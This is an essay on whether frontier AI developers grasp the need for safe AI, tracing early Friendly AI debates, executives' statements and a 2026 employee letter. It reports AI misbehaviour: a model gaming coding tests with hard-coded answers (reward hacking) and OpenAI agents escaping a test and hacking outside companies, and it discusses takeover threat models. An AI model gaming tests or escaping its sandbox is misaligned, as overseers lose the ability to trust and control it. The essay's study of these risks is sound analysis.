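# Do the Teams Building Powerful AI Understand the Need to Make It Safe?

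## What it means for developers to understand the need for safe AI

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that acts to benefit people without harming them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applies the term to any system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky then worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought the future of humanity was at stake, and he expected the leading AI projects to have the people best able to deal with the problem. Several companies now openly aim to build such systems, so whether he was right about those people has practical consequences.

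Most researchers today speak instead of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Alignment differs somewhat from Friendliness, since a system that helps a poisoner is aligned with its user but is not Friendly. The systems at issue are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of mental work, and superintelligence, which would greatly exceed the best people at nearly all of it. The companies closest to building either are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

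Alignment is a problem because training can reward behaviour that developers don't want. For example, developers teach a language model to write programs by giving it a task, running automatic tests on the program it produces, and adjusting the model to make programs that pass more likely. They want working programs, but the training rewards any program that passes the tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests try it on three lists. A function that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers will pass, even though it can't sort any other list. This happens in practice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Even *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which finds the case for AI-caused extinction meritless, counts this kind of "reward hacking" among the most plausible future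 risks.

A fake sorting function wastes a few hours of someone's time. The worry behind Friendly AI is that a system with far more power to act could fail in the same way. Yudkowsky's illustration in 2001 was an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. He also imagined an AI trained on smiling faces that ends up satisfied with microscopic pictures of smiles. In a reply that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories* (2008), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that nobody should assume such a system would be unable to make distinctions "that are trivial to current humans". Hibbard is right that a capable system could tell a smile from a drawing of one, but the coding case suggests that this may not be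 enough. A model may have all the information it needs to see that the user wants a real sorting function, and training can still push it towards the fake.

Developers do both capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. People dispute the boundary because some work does both. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched for problems and fixed the ones it found. A model that follows instructions is safer in one respect and also sells better.

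### Five senses of "understanding"

Saying that a developer understands the need for safe AI can mean that its people have heard of the problem, know the arguments, believe the stakes are real, have a plan, or make sacrifices for safety. Each of these meanings requires a different kind of evidence.

It is easiest to find out whether people have heard of the problem, because one can ask them. Alexander Kruel, a blogger, did so by email between 2011 and 2013 and published the answers on the discussion site LessWrong. The site's page *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* preserves his questions and gives his aim as estimating "academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". But an answer may reveal very little else. Eyal Dechter's *Is AI scary?* (2013) responded to a newspaper essay about the singularity, the idea that machines will design ever smarter machines. Dechter, who was working on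 an AI algorithm himself, summarised the idea with an "I guess" and said he was "not remotely worried". His post shows that he had heard of the problem, but it is poor evidence that he knew the case for it.

Someone who knows the arguments can state them in a form that their proponents would accept and identify any premise that fails. Published rebuttals and records of technical discussion are good evidence of this knowledge. Knowing the arguments doesn't require agreeing with them, and several of the best-informed people in this report disagreed.

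Belief in the stakes is harder to observe, because people can easily talk about danger without believing in it. A founder may find it useful to sound grave in front of legislators and calm in front of investors. The evidence is stronger when a person gives the same estimate to different audiences, or gave it before there was anything to gain. It also matters which danger the person has in mind. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all the AI leaders whom its reporters ask in private name the same worst fear, a lethal pathogen that a bad actor creates with a model's help. In that scenario the AI does what its user wants, so a leader can worry deeply about it without ever having considered a system whose goals went wrong in training.

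A team has a plan if it has written down in advance which findings would make it change course and what it would then do, in enough detail for an outsider to check. A plan is better evidence than a speech that a team understands the need for safety, but a legal department can write a plan even if nobody believes in the danger.

The strongest evidence that developers understand the need for safe AI is that they make sacrifices for it, such as delaying a profitable model, giving scarce computing time to safety research, or stopping a training run. Economists call such an act a costly signal, because someone who did not hold the belief would have to give up too much to fake it. A sacrifice does not count if the company would have made it anyway, such as holding back a model because it crashes.

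### The forecast of 2001 and Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky had drawn part of this distinction himself. He listed separately the intelligence needed to build an AI, to invent a theory of Friendliness, to apply that theory, and to accept that Friendliness is necessary, and he thought these quantities would help decide the outcome. His forecast largely treated them as one. It appears in a passage on regulation (section 6.2.1 of version 1.0, though Hibbard cites it as 4.2.1) that explains why he did not want Congress to write his ideas into law. He argued that a safeguard already existed because "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who would be the most likely to cope. He preferred that selection process to a committee of elderly and distinguished scientists. He also doubted that anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a Friendly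 AI.

His optimism was conditional. He expected the Friendliness part of a project to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest, so a careful team would lose little speed. That would hold only while there was enough computing power for AI but not a vast excess. With too much, brute-force methods such as directed evolution would rival deliberate design, Friendliness would take up the largest share of the effort, and a project that "cheated" would win. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten first-rank projects in the field, but not a hundred. If money mattered more than the researchers' intelligence, safety would depend on how widely the AI community had accepted a workable theory.

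The last condition seems to be the one we now have evidence about. Frontier developers need enormous computing budgets, and they get a model's behaviour by training it, whereas Yudkowsky pictured programmers designing a goal system. Talent still matters a great deal, but by his own terms the safeguard was weaker than his forecast implied, and more depended on whether people across the field saw the need for safe AI.

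Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, disputed the forecast on different grounds. He granted that breakthroughs would come from individual researchers, many of whom would want AI to serve everyone. But he argued that wealthy organisations would get hold of the ideas by reading them, hiring the researchers, buying the work or, in the case of governments, seizing it. The most powerful AIs would run on computers that cost five billion dollars, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. The owners of those computers would set the AIs' values, with corporations choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power. He proposed a public movement strong enough to force regulation on the owners, as earlier movements had done over dangerous products and pollution.

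Hibbard predicted the ownership of AI better than Yudkowsky did, but his argument proves less about safety than it seems to. An owner who wants profit has good reason to want a machine that obeys and doesn't kill customers. Greed alone is therefore a reason to expect an AI that is aligned with the company and indifferent to everyone else, which is a failure of Friendliness, but not an AI that nobody controls. To expect that, we must also assume that the owners misjudge the danger or believe a rival will go ahead whatever they do. Hibbard's remedy also faces a difficulty that Yudkowsky had raised, because legislators would have to understand the problem too. Hibbard did establish that the people who need to understand it are those who can order or stop a training run. The convictions of the staff matter to the extent that they influence those people.

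### Yudkowsky's reversal and Legg's answer

Within a few years, Yudkowsky had abandoned the reasoning behind his 2001 forecast. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in late 2002 he went back to the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have ended in disaster. He concluded that even the best available project could still kill everyone, because the difficulty of the problem does not depend on the ability of the people attempting it. This is a sound objection to the forecast, which compared the leading projects with lesser ones and left open whether the leaders would be good enough.

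He also thought the fear of losing to a rival moved AGI researchers more than the fear of causing a catastrophe by their own mistake. They could picture the headlines if they lost, and those with companies knew that venture capital runs out, but a catastrophe was not real to them "on quite the same level". His evidence was the answer he kept hearing when he raised Friendly AI, that a team which slows down for safety will lose to one that doesn't care. He had once said such things himself. He had published a near-book-length plan for safe AI in 2001, but he later wrote that even after he took up Friendly AI, he had not emotionally believed that failure was possible.

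The confession is good evidence about Yudkowsky but weaker evidence about anyone else, and he admitted that it is "unsafe to say what other people are thinking". He had in mind mostly individual enthusiasts and heads of small ventures, and he held a low opinion of them. *Magical Categories* calls most would-be builders of AGI "utterly unsuited to the task". The answer about rivals is also ambiguous, because a researcher who fully believed that a careless AGI would kill everyone would dread a careless rival at least as much as a researcher who only wanted to win. We could tell them apart only by seeing what each does with a secure lead, or when the rival offers to slow down. Even vivid fear does not always stop people from working on AI. Benjamin Kuipers writes in *What about the Singularity?*, an undated essay, that on some days the AI technologies he works with "scare the daylights out of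 me".

Shane Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand, left the most consequential reply in the comments under the essay. He understood Yudkowsky's strategy as solving Friendliness before building a powerful AGI, and he thought this was risky. Anyone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design, he wrote, "will probably miss some important things". He also thought the solution would probably take longer than the first powerful AGI, so somebody else would build one in the meantime. He added that most AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. Given that, he preferred a first machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. Since the first powerful AGI was likely to be the one that mattered, he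 aimed to make it as safe as possible.

Yudkowsky answered that safety cannot be added to a design as a separate component. He described Friendly AI as the AGI problem with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable. He considered the problem pass or fail, regardless of how much time anyone had to solve it.

A little arithmetic shows where they differ. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if a careless team builds the first powerful AGI, and *c* the chance if a team that has done some safety work builds it. Let *q* be the amount by which a cautious team's entry into the field raises the probability that a cautious team builds the first AGI. Its entry then lowers the total risk by *q*(*r* − *c*), minus whatever risk it adds by making everyone hurry. With invented numbers in the spirit of Legg's remark, *r* = 0.95, *c* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, the gain before subtracting that added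 risk is seven percentage points, which is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. If Yudkowsky is right that partial solutions nearly always fail, *c* is about equal to *r*, and the gain vanishes, leaving only the risk added by hurrying.

The evidence from models built so far favors Legg. Developers found many of the faults by looking at working systems, and partial fixes have helped. Yudkowsky's position concerns systems so powerful that a failure could not be undone. Barnett and colleagues quote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which he and Nate Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to overpower them, and that the ideas must then work afterwards on the first try. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line, and expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Success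 with weaker systems cannot settle that dispute, but it is evidence against the view that partial safety work is worthless.

Legg acted on his opinion by co-founding DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI, and he went on to lead its AGI technical safety team. In a 2023 profile in TIME, he described asking job applicants how they felt about AGI and its risks, a subject that many people then found "completely bonkers". He also estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028, and a 70 per cent chance that he and others would by then have worked out how to make such systems behave as intended. In 2008 he had expected safety to take longer than AGI, but he now thought it somewhat more likely than AGI to be ready by 2028. He may have learned from the work, much of which, he argued, had dealt with difficulties that early researchers foresaw. Or years of building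 AI may have made it more comfortable for him to be hopeful. We can't tell which from the estimates alone. Even taken at face value, they left a 30 per cent chance that the problem would still be unsolved in 2028, when he thought AGI as likely as not to exist.

### What developers had heard by 2013

Legg reported that researchers thought the subject was nuts, which implies that they had at least heard of it from him. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave the Singularity Institute money, doubted that even this awareness was widespread. In an edited transcript of a phone call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he said the AI developers he had spoken to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and he knew of between two and five research groups he would call safety-conscious.

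Tallinn's remark is modest evidence, because he did not say how many developers he had spoken to or where they worked, and "not necessarily" allows that many were aware. In the same call he gave the counterexample of Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a later blog post that collected researchers who took the matter seriously, quotes one who thought it "prudent to consider the issue of friendly AI". He also observed that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI, which would explain much of the silence, since people who do not expect AI to succeed will not spend much time on what happens if it does.

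The call had a third participant, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. He had heard the argument and could discuss it, but he was unconvinced by how its proponents framed it. Tallinn compared their work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might or might not be a bomb, that it might look very different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they most likely would not apply to what actually happened. A survey question about awareness would not have distinguished him from someone who accepted the argument.

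In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, met Holden Karnofsky (who had interviewed Tallinn), Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that a reasonable level of concern was "way, way beyond" anything then visible in AI projects. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to a future project that was about to destroy the world, because the project would need to have worked with that level of concern from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose engineers choose the whole architecture so that they can get guarantees about its behaviour. He predicted that the quickest route to AGI would be "some massive kluge of machine learning" without such an architecture.

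Steinhardt and Amodei disputed the standard. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add safety. Amodei doubted that a system would be dangerous merely because it contained parts, such as learned vision, whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He would accept a statistical vision module in a Friendly AI, but not statistical parts that set policy or let the system modify itself. He also did not believe that statistical testing could establish even a 90 per cent chance that a superintelligence would behave well.

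Yudkowsky measured concern partly by whether a project designed for safety from the ground up, so a team that cared intensely but shared Steinhardt's view of the engineering would have scored low. His verdict on the field is one expert's judgement that projects fell short of his standard, and we can't tell from it whether they were indifferent to safety or disagreed with him about method. Two later censuses, in 2017 and 2020, at least covered the question for a whole list of AGI projects.

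### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has tried to build AGI since the 1990s, heard the case for safety early and kept building. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he recalled that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in 2000 to persuade the team to stop or, failing that, to think very hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him a programming language he was developing to create AGI. Goertzel later held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, which helped fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog.

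He gave his reasons in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity. What he could not find, after at least skimming everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, was a clear argument that this was likely, and so he had to assemble one. In the full text, which IEET, a technology-ethics institute, republished, he reconstructed four premises:

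1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into disregarding them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: it improves itself over and over, too fast for people to stop it.
4. A hard takeoff from a design that is not provably Friendly will probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

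Goertzel found the first premise fairly plausible and rejected or doubted the rest. Human values had changed through history, and they seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He said he had no strong sense of how likely the fourth premise was. He later dismissed the first premise as irrelevant because "nobody is advocating building a random mind", as quoted in a draft LessWrong essay, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*.

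That last point is a good one. Developers choose the training data and the objective, so the minds they produce come from a narrow and heavily biased selection. How far the bias reaches is an empirical question, and the fake sorting function shows that it can miss what developers intended. Goertzel was also persuasive in arguing against the demand for proof. A proof about a physical machine depends on our current understanding of physics, and it needs a precise statement of a goal that nobody can state precisely. But the danger does not depend on that demand. One can give up on mathematical proof and still hold that a team should not build a superintelligence until it has other strong evidence that the system is safe.

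Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was fair in 2010 but is now out of date. The draft on LessWrong was one attempt to fill the gap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then made the case at book length in *Superintelligence*, and Goertzel answered him in a long journal article (Goertzel, 2015). Yudkowsky and Soares published their own book in 2025. Two months after Goertzel's latest reply, Barnett and colleagues, who are themselves AI developers, still wrote that there was "no standard argument to respond to", although they allowed that the new book came closer to one than anything else. They are partly right, since proponents disagree about which premises matter most, but developers can no longer say that nobody has written the argument down.

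Goertzel also insisted that showing a disaster is possible is different from showing it is likely. He was right, but this also limits his own conclusion that holding off from AGI because of speculative concerns is "an extremely bad idea". Weighing the chance of extinction against the diseases AGI might cure and the other technological dangers it might help contain requires at least a rough upper limit on that chance, and he offered none.

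Goertzel proposed experiments in place of proof. Researchers would build early AGI systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' helpers, study their ethics along with their abilities, and work towards a theory. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep watch over dangerous technology. The first part resembles what happened. Systems of middling ability arrived well before any superintelligence, and people could study the faults that appeared in use, including cheating and flattery. That favours Goertzel and Legg over anyone who expected no warning. The final decision is the weak point, because Goertzel named no body that could make it and doubted in the same essay that the human race would ever voluntarily halt technological progress. The people who own the machines would decide, as Hibbard had argued seven years before.

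## What company leaders say and who signs joint statements

The people who can order or stop a training run also talk publicly about its dangers, some of them often. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records what the heads of nine leading AI companies had said about catastrophic risk by 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce such risks, so it is not neutral, but it links its quotations to their sources and notes which leaders had said nothing.

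Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives some of the plainest warnings. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* repeated the figure a year later. He also said Anthropic mostly worries about threats "to the lives of millions of people". In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

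Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his tone more than the other leaders. Future of Life Institute researchers compared his statements in the December 2025 edition of the index. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and asked the US Senate for federal licensing. By 2025 he was writing that the singularity would feel "impressive but manageable", and he told Congress that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In July 2026, after OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test and hacked at least two outside companies, he raised the danger again, telling reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need to pace" AI as models grow more capable.

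Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that nobody knows how controllable superintelligence will be, and that the field may face "really hard problems that are harder than we guess today". He has also said he would support a pause. But Google owns DeepMind, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". When he discussed risks in 2026, he named the digital divide and changes to the workforce. Hassabis's warnings are therefore good evidence of his own views, but much weaker evidence of what the people who approve Google's budgets think.

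Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he worried about an untrustworthy government or company getting hold of a very strong AI, and he listed deception by the AI itself among "longer-term theoretical risks". Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, co-wrote a 2025 paper warning that rogue actors could use such systems to make bioweapons. Since joining Meta, he has spoken of responsibility mainly as something customers will demand. Both worries are about misuse, and they don't show that either man has thought much about alignment.

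Elon Musk of xAI called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in 2024 he put the chance of it going bad at 10 to 20 per cent. In 2026 he told the jury in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all". xAI's communications leave out extreme risks.

Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral said in February 2026 that warnings about extreme risks were in many cases "distraction tactics", and that the greater near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He had earlier dismissed the pursuit of AGI as an attempt to create God, and said he did not believe in God.

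The heads of the Chinese companies say the least about catastrophic risk. Alibaba's leaders rarely mention it. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek hardly speaks in public, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so we can infer almost nothing about his opinions from his silence. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, spoke gloomily at a state-backed conference that year, but about job losses. The exception is Zhang Peng of Z.ai. In October 2025 he signed a statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. On paper, this is a stronger demand than any of the American heads' calls for a coordinated pause. However, Z.ai's corporate communications don't discuss extreme risks.

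### The one-sentence statement of 2023

Joint statements have an advantage over interviews because everyone who signs agrees to the same words. The best known before 2026 came from the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, in May 2023. Its signatories declared in 22 words that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed, along with hundreds of scientists and other experts. Shane Legg and two co-founders of xAI also signed.

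Many of these people had not signed an earlier letter that called for a pause. Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) observed that the new statement hardly contained more nuance but had dropped the call for a pause. The signatories named the worst possible outcome but made no commitments. After signing, none of these three chief executives could say that he had not heard of the danger or that he considered it too silly to discuss.

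### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing and training their successors. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society might need the option to gain time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown across all frontier AI development.

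They made one request, that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the speed of automated AI development. The technical tools would presumably include ways for one country to check what another is training, since nobody will keep to a limit that rivals can secretly ignore.

The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down or stop, and they named no level of capability at which one should. Some press coverage misreported this, including the headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause".

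Some signatories want more than others. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his personal comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Both could sign because the wording left that disagreement open. The blogger Mowshowitz praised the drafting for this reason in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and noted that the signatories had also avoided spelling out the full danger. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, was glad of the statement but called it "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could refer either to models breaking out of test environments or to AI replacing humanity. He is right that the phrase is ambiguous, and this limits what we can learn from a signature. The 2026 signatories asked for something fairly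 specific but did not mention extinction, which the 2023 signatories had named without asking for any particular action.

The letter's senior signatories include Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. So did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google; and John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the first day that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the letter.

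Mowshowitz found one company conspicuously absent, xAI, which was by then part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk had been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone else on the institute's list of company heads. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists Mistral among the companies whose employees signed, despite Mensch's opinion of the subject. A company head's statements seem to be a poor guide to what its staff will sign.

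The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on the evening of publication to more than 1,200 the next day. By 2 August it had reached 1,324, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had signed (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

### What share of the staff signed?

The letter has more than a thousand signatures, but the companies most of them come from have grown very large. akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list late on 28 July. It has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere.

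The number of people who could have signed is harder to establish. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, took headcounts from LinkedIn on the same day. These depend on what people write in their profiles and may include contractors or people who have left. LinkedIn's number for OpenAI is more than twice the "roughly 4,500" in *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), a staff chart last updated on 16 July. For Anthropic, LinkedIn's number is 5,567, while the recruitment site TrueUp gives 4,000. The table divides the number of signatures on 28 July by each of these headcounts.

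| Company | Signatories | Headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 4,000 (TrueUp) | 13.3% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 (Palazzolo) | 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, DeepMind only) | 1.9% |

Palazzolo's figure for OpenAI is probably too low, because Fortune (2026) had already relayed the same number in March, along with OpenAI's plan to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of the year. If OpenAI hired at an even pace, it had about 6,000 employees in late July, and about 5.5 per cent of them signed.

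Google's share is probably too high, because the signatories gave their employer as Google and some work outside DeepMind, including a security officer in the cloud business. Dividing by Google's entire workforce of well over 100,000 people would bring the share below 0.2 per cent. Meta's 62 signatories are well under 1 per cent of its tens of thousands of employees, but most of those employees don't build AI models, so the signatories may be a much larger share of its AI laboratory. Anthropic comes first, OpenAI second and Google third whichever figures we use.

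The roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees who did not sign the letter are not necessarily unconcerned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the staff are seriously worried, and that 18 per cent of them sign but only 1 per cent of the others do. Then 9.5 per cent of all staff would sign, which is almost exactly the actual share based on the LinkedIn headcount. About 95 per cent of signatories would be worried, so a signature would be strong evidence of concern. But 45 per cent of those who did not sign would also be worried, hardly fewer than in the company as a whole, so not signing would be very weak evidence that someone was unconcerned.

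Many worried people probably did not sign. The list grew by 190 names in its first five days, and most of those people were probably already worried but had not seen the letter or wanted to know who else had signed. Others may agree with Soares that the letter is too weak, distrust the US government, which the letter appeals to, or prefer not to be on any public list. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the senior names at the top of the list, but Hassabis has said he would support a pause, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

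The ranking of the companies needs similar care. Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI, so one would expect a higher share of its employees to sign. But its chief executive had signed the letter and the company had endorsed it, so an Anthropic employee risked little by signing and might even have felt pressure to. The gap between Anthropic and Google is therefore partly due to signing being easier at Anthropic. Finding out how many employees are worried would require surveying a random sample of them.

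### The charge of fear marketing

Many people suspect that company leaders talk about catastrophe because it is good for business. Some think the warnings advertise the product, since a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. Mensch instead accuses large companies of exaggerating the danger to obtain regulations that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

The suspicion grew in 2026 because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. On 1 June, three days before it called for a global pause mechanism, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. By September, Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, had discussed fear of human extinction as a possible risk factor in the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. That month a senior Anthropic researcher publicly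 backed a warning from a colleague who had resigned, and Axios reported that many people saw his post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing".

Several of these people said the same things before they had a product to sell, so they cannot have invented the fear to promote one. Legg wrote about machines that would "only probably kill us" two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Musk gave his 2014 warning before he helped found OpenAI, and long before xAI. Altman made his gloomiest remark in 2015, when OpenAI was still a plan or at most a few weeks old and had no product. Jaan Tallinn put the risk of an AGI disaster in double digits in 2011, a decade before he led Anthropic's first major funding round.

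The reply works less well for Amodei, who is now the main target of the charge. He discussed the argument with Tallinn in 2011, ten years before Anthropic existed, but he doubted then that the danger was real. He may have changed his mind because of what he learned while building models, as many researchers have. His early record shows a long interest in the problem, but not that he reached his present estimate of the danger before he had a commercial stake.

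Someone's old statements also don't show why he repeats them today or stops. Altman became calmer as OpenAI had more to sell, at least until the break-ins of July 2026, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear sold AI. Politics explains his changes of tone better than advertising does. He asked for licensing in 2023, when legislators were frightened, and opposed government approval in 2025, when Washington's main concern was staying ahead of China. He could have sincerely held the same belief for ten years and still chosen carefully when to mention it.

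The Future of Life Institute also records how the companies responded to proposed laws. In 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety requirements on AI developers. If they wanted regulation to keep out small companies, as Mensch claims, they should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman later helped to found a political group that has raised over $125 million to fight "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release. Mensch's accusation fits Anthropic better, which gave cautious support to SB 1047 in the end, endorsed a later Californian law, and gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI also endorsed a safety bill in Illinois.

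This record clears OpenAI and Google of one charge, but it makes it more plausible that their leaders don't believe the danger is as grave as they have said, since they fought so many of the rules meant to reduce it. They could answer that the rules were badly written, and some may have been. The institute's reviewers concluded that what leaders say is "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Mensch also has a commercial interest, since he runs one of the smaller companies that regulation would burden, so his calm about the danger deserves as much suspicion as Amodei's warnings.

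Anthropic's prospectus is a further test of whether the company used fear to raise its share price, because if it did, it would have put that fear in front of investors. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) emphasized the 80 pages that an early draft devoted to risks, but a risk section covers everything that could hurt the business. Mowshowitz read the public version closely when it appeared in October, and his *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought the company was trying to sound normal and was downplaying the danger "quite a lot". Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) pointed out that securities law required the company to include its warning. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares on 19 November.

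This is evidence against the simple theory that talk of extinction is marketing, since Anthropic's bankers and lawyers apparently did not think it would attract investors. But it also counts somewhat against the company's candour, because Anthropic said less about extinction to investors than its chief executive says to journalists. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests against "the long-term benefit of humanity". Mowshowitz also reports that the company described automating AI research as central to its business plan. Three months earlier, Amodei had signed a letter about the dangers of such automation.

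### Cheap talk and what it costs to sign

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Such a statement can be honest, but unlike a costly signal, it can't help listeners tell whether the speaker believes it.

The 2023 statement is weak evidence of what the chief executives who signed it believed, since they gave up nothing and looked responsible. The recent offers to pause are not much stronger evidence. As the Future of Life Institute observes, every offer would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that all could verify. A leader who truly fears a race would make this offer, but so would one who is confident that China will never agree. None of the companies has promised to pause first or defined what would trigger or end a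 pause.

*Pacing the Frontier* has the same weakness when used as evidence about the companies that endorsed it, because they also had ordinary reasons to want an orderly process in Washington. The government had recently suspended Anthropic's newest models for several weeks and delayed the full release of one of OpenAI's, and the administration was due to finish its framework for regulating frontier models within days. On the morning the letter came out, The Information described the two rivals as allies in Washington "in the interest of self-preservation". That summer, OpenAI also signed a letter, begun by Microsoft, against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

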